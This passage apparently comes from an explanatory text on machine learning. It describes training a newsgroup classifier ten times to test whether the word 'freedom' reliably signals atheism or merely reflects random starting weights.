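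A developer could do this on a smaller scale by training the newsgroup network ten times. If "freedom" counts as evidence for atheism in all ten networks, the association probably comes from the posts and would return the next time she trained on them. If it does in only six, the association depends largely on the random starting weights, and she would have to check the word again in the network she decides to use.
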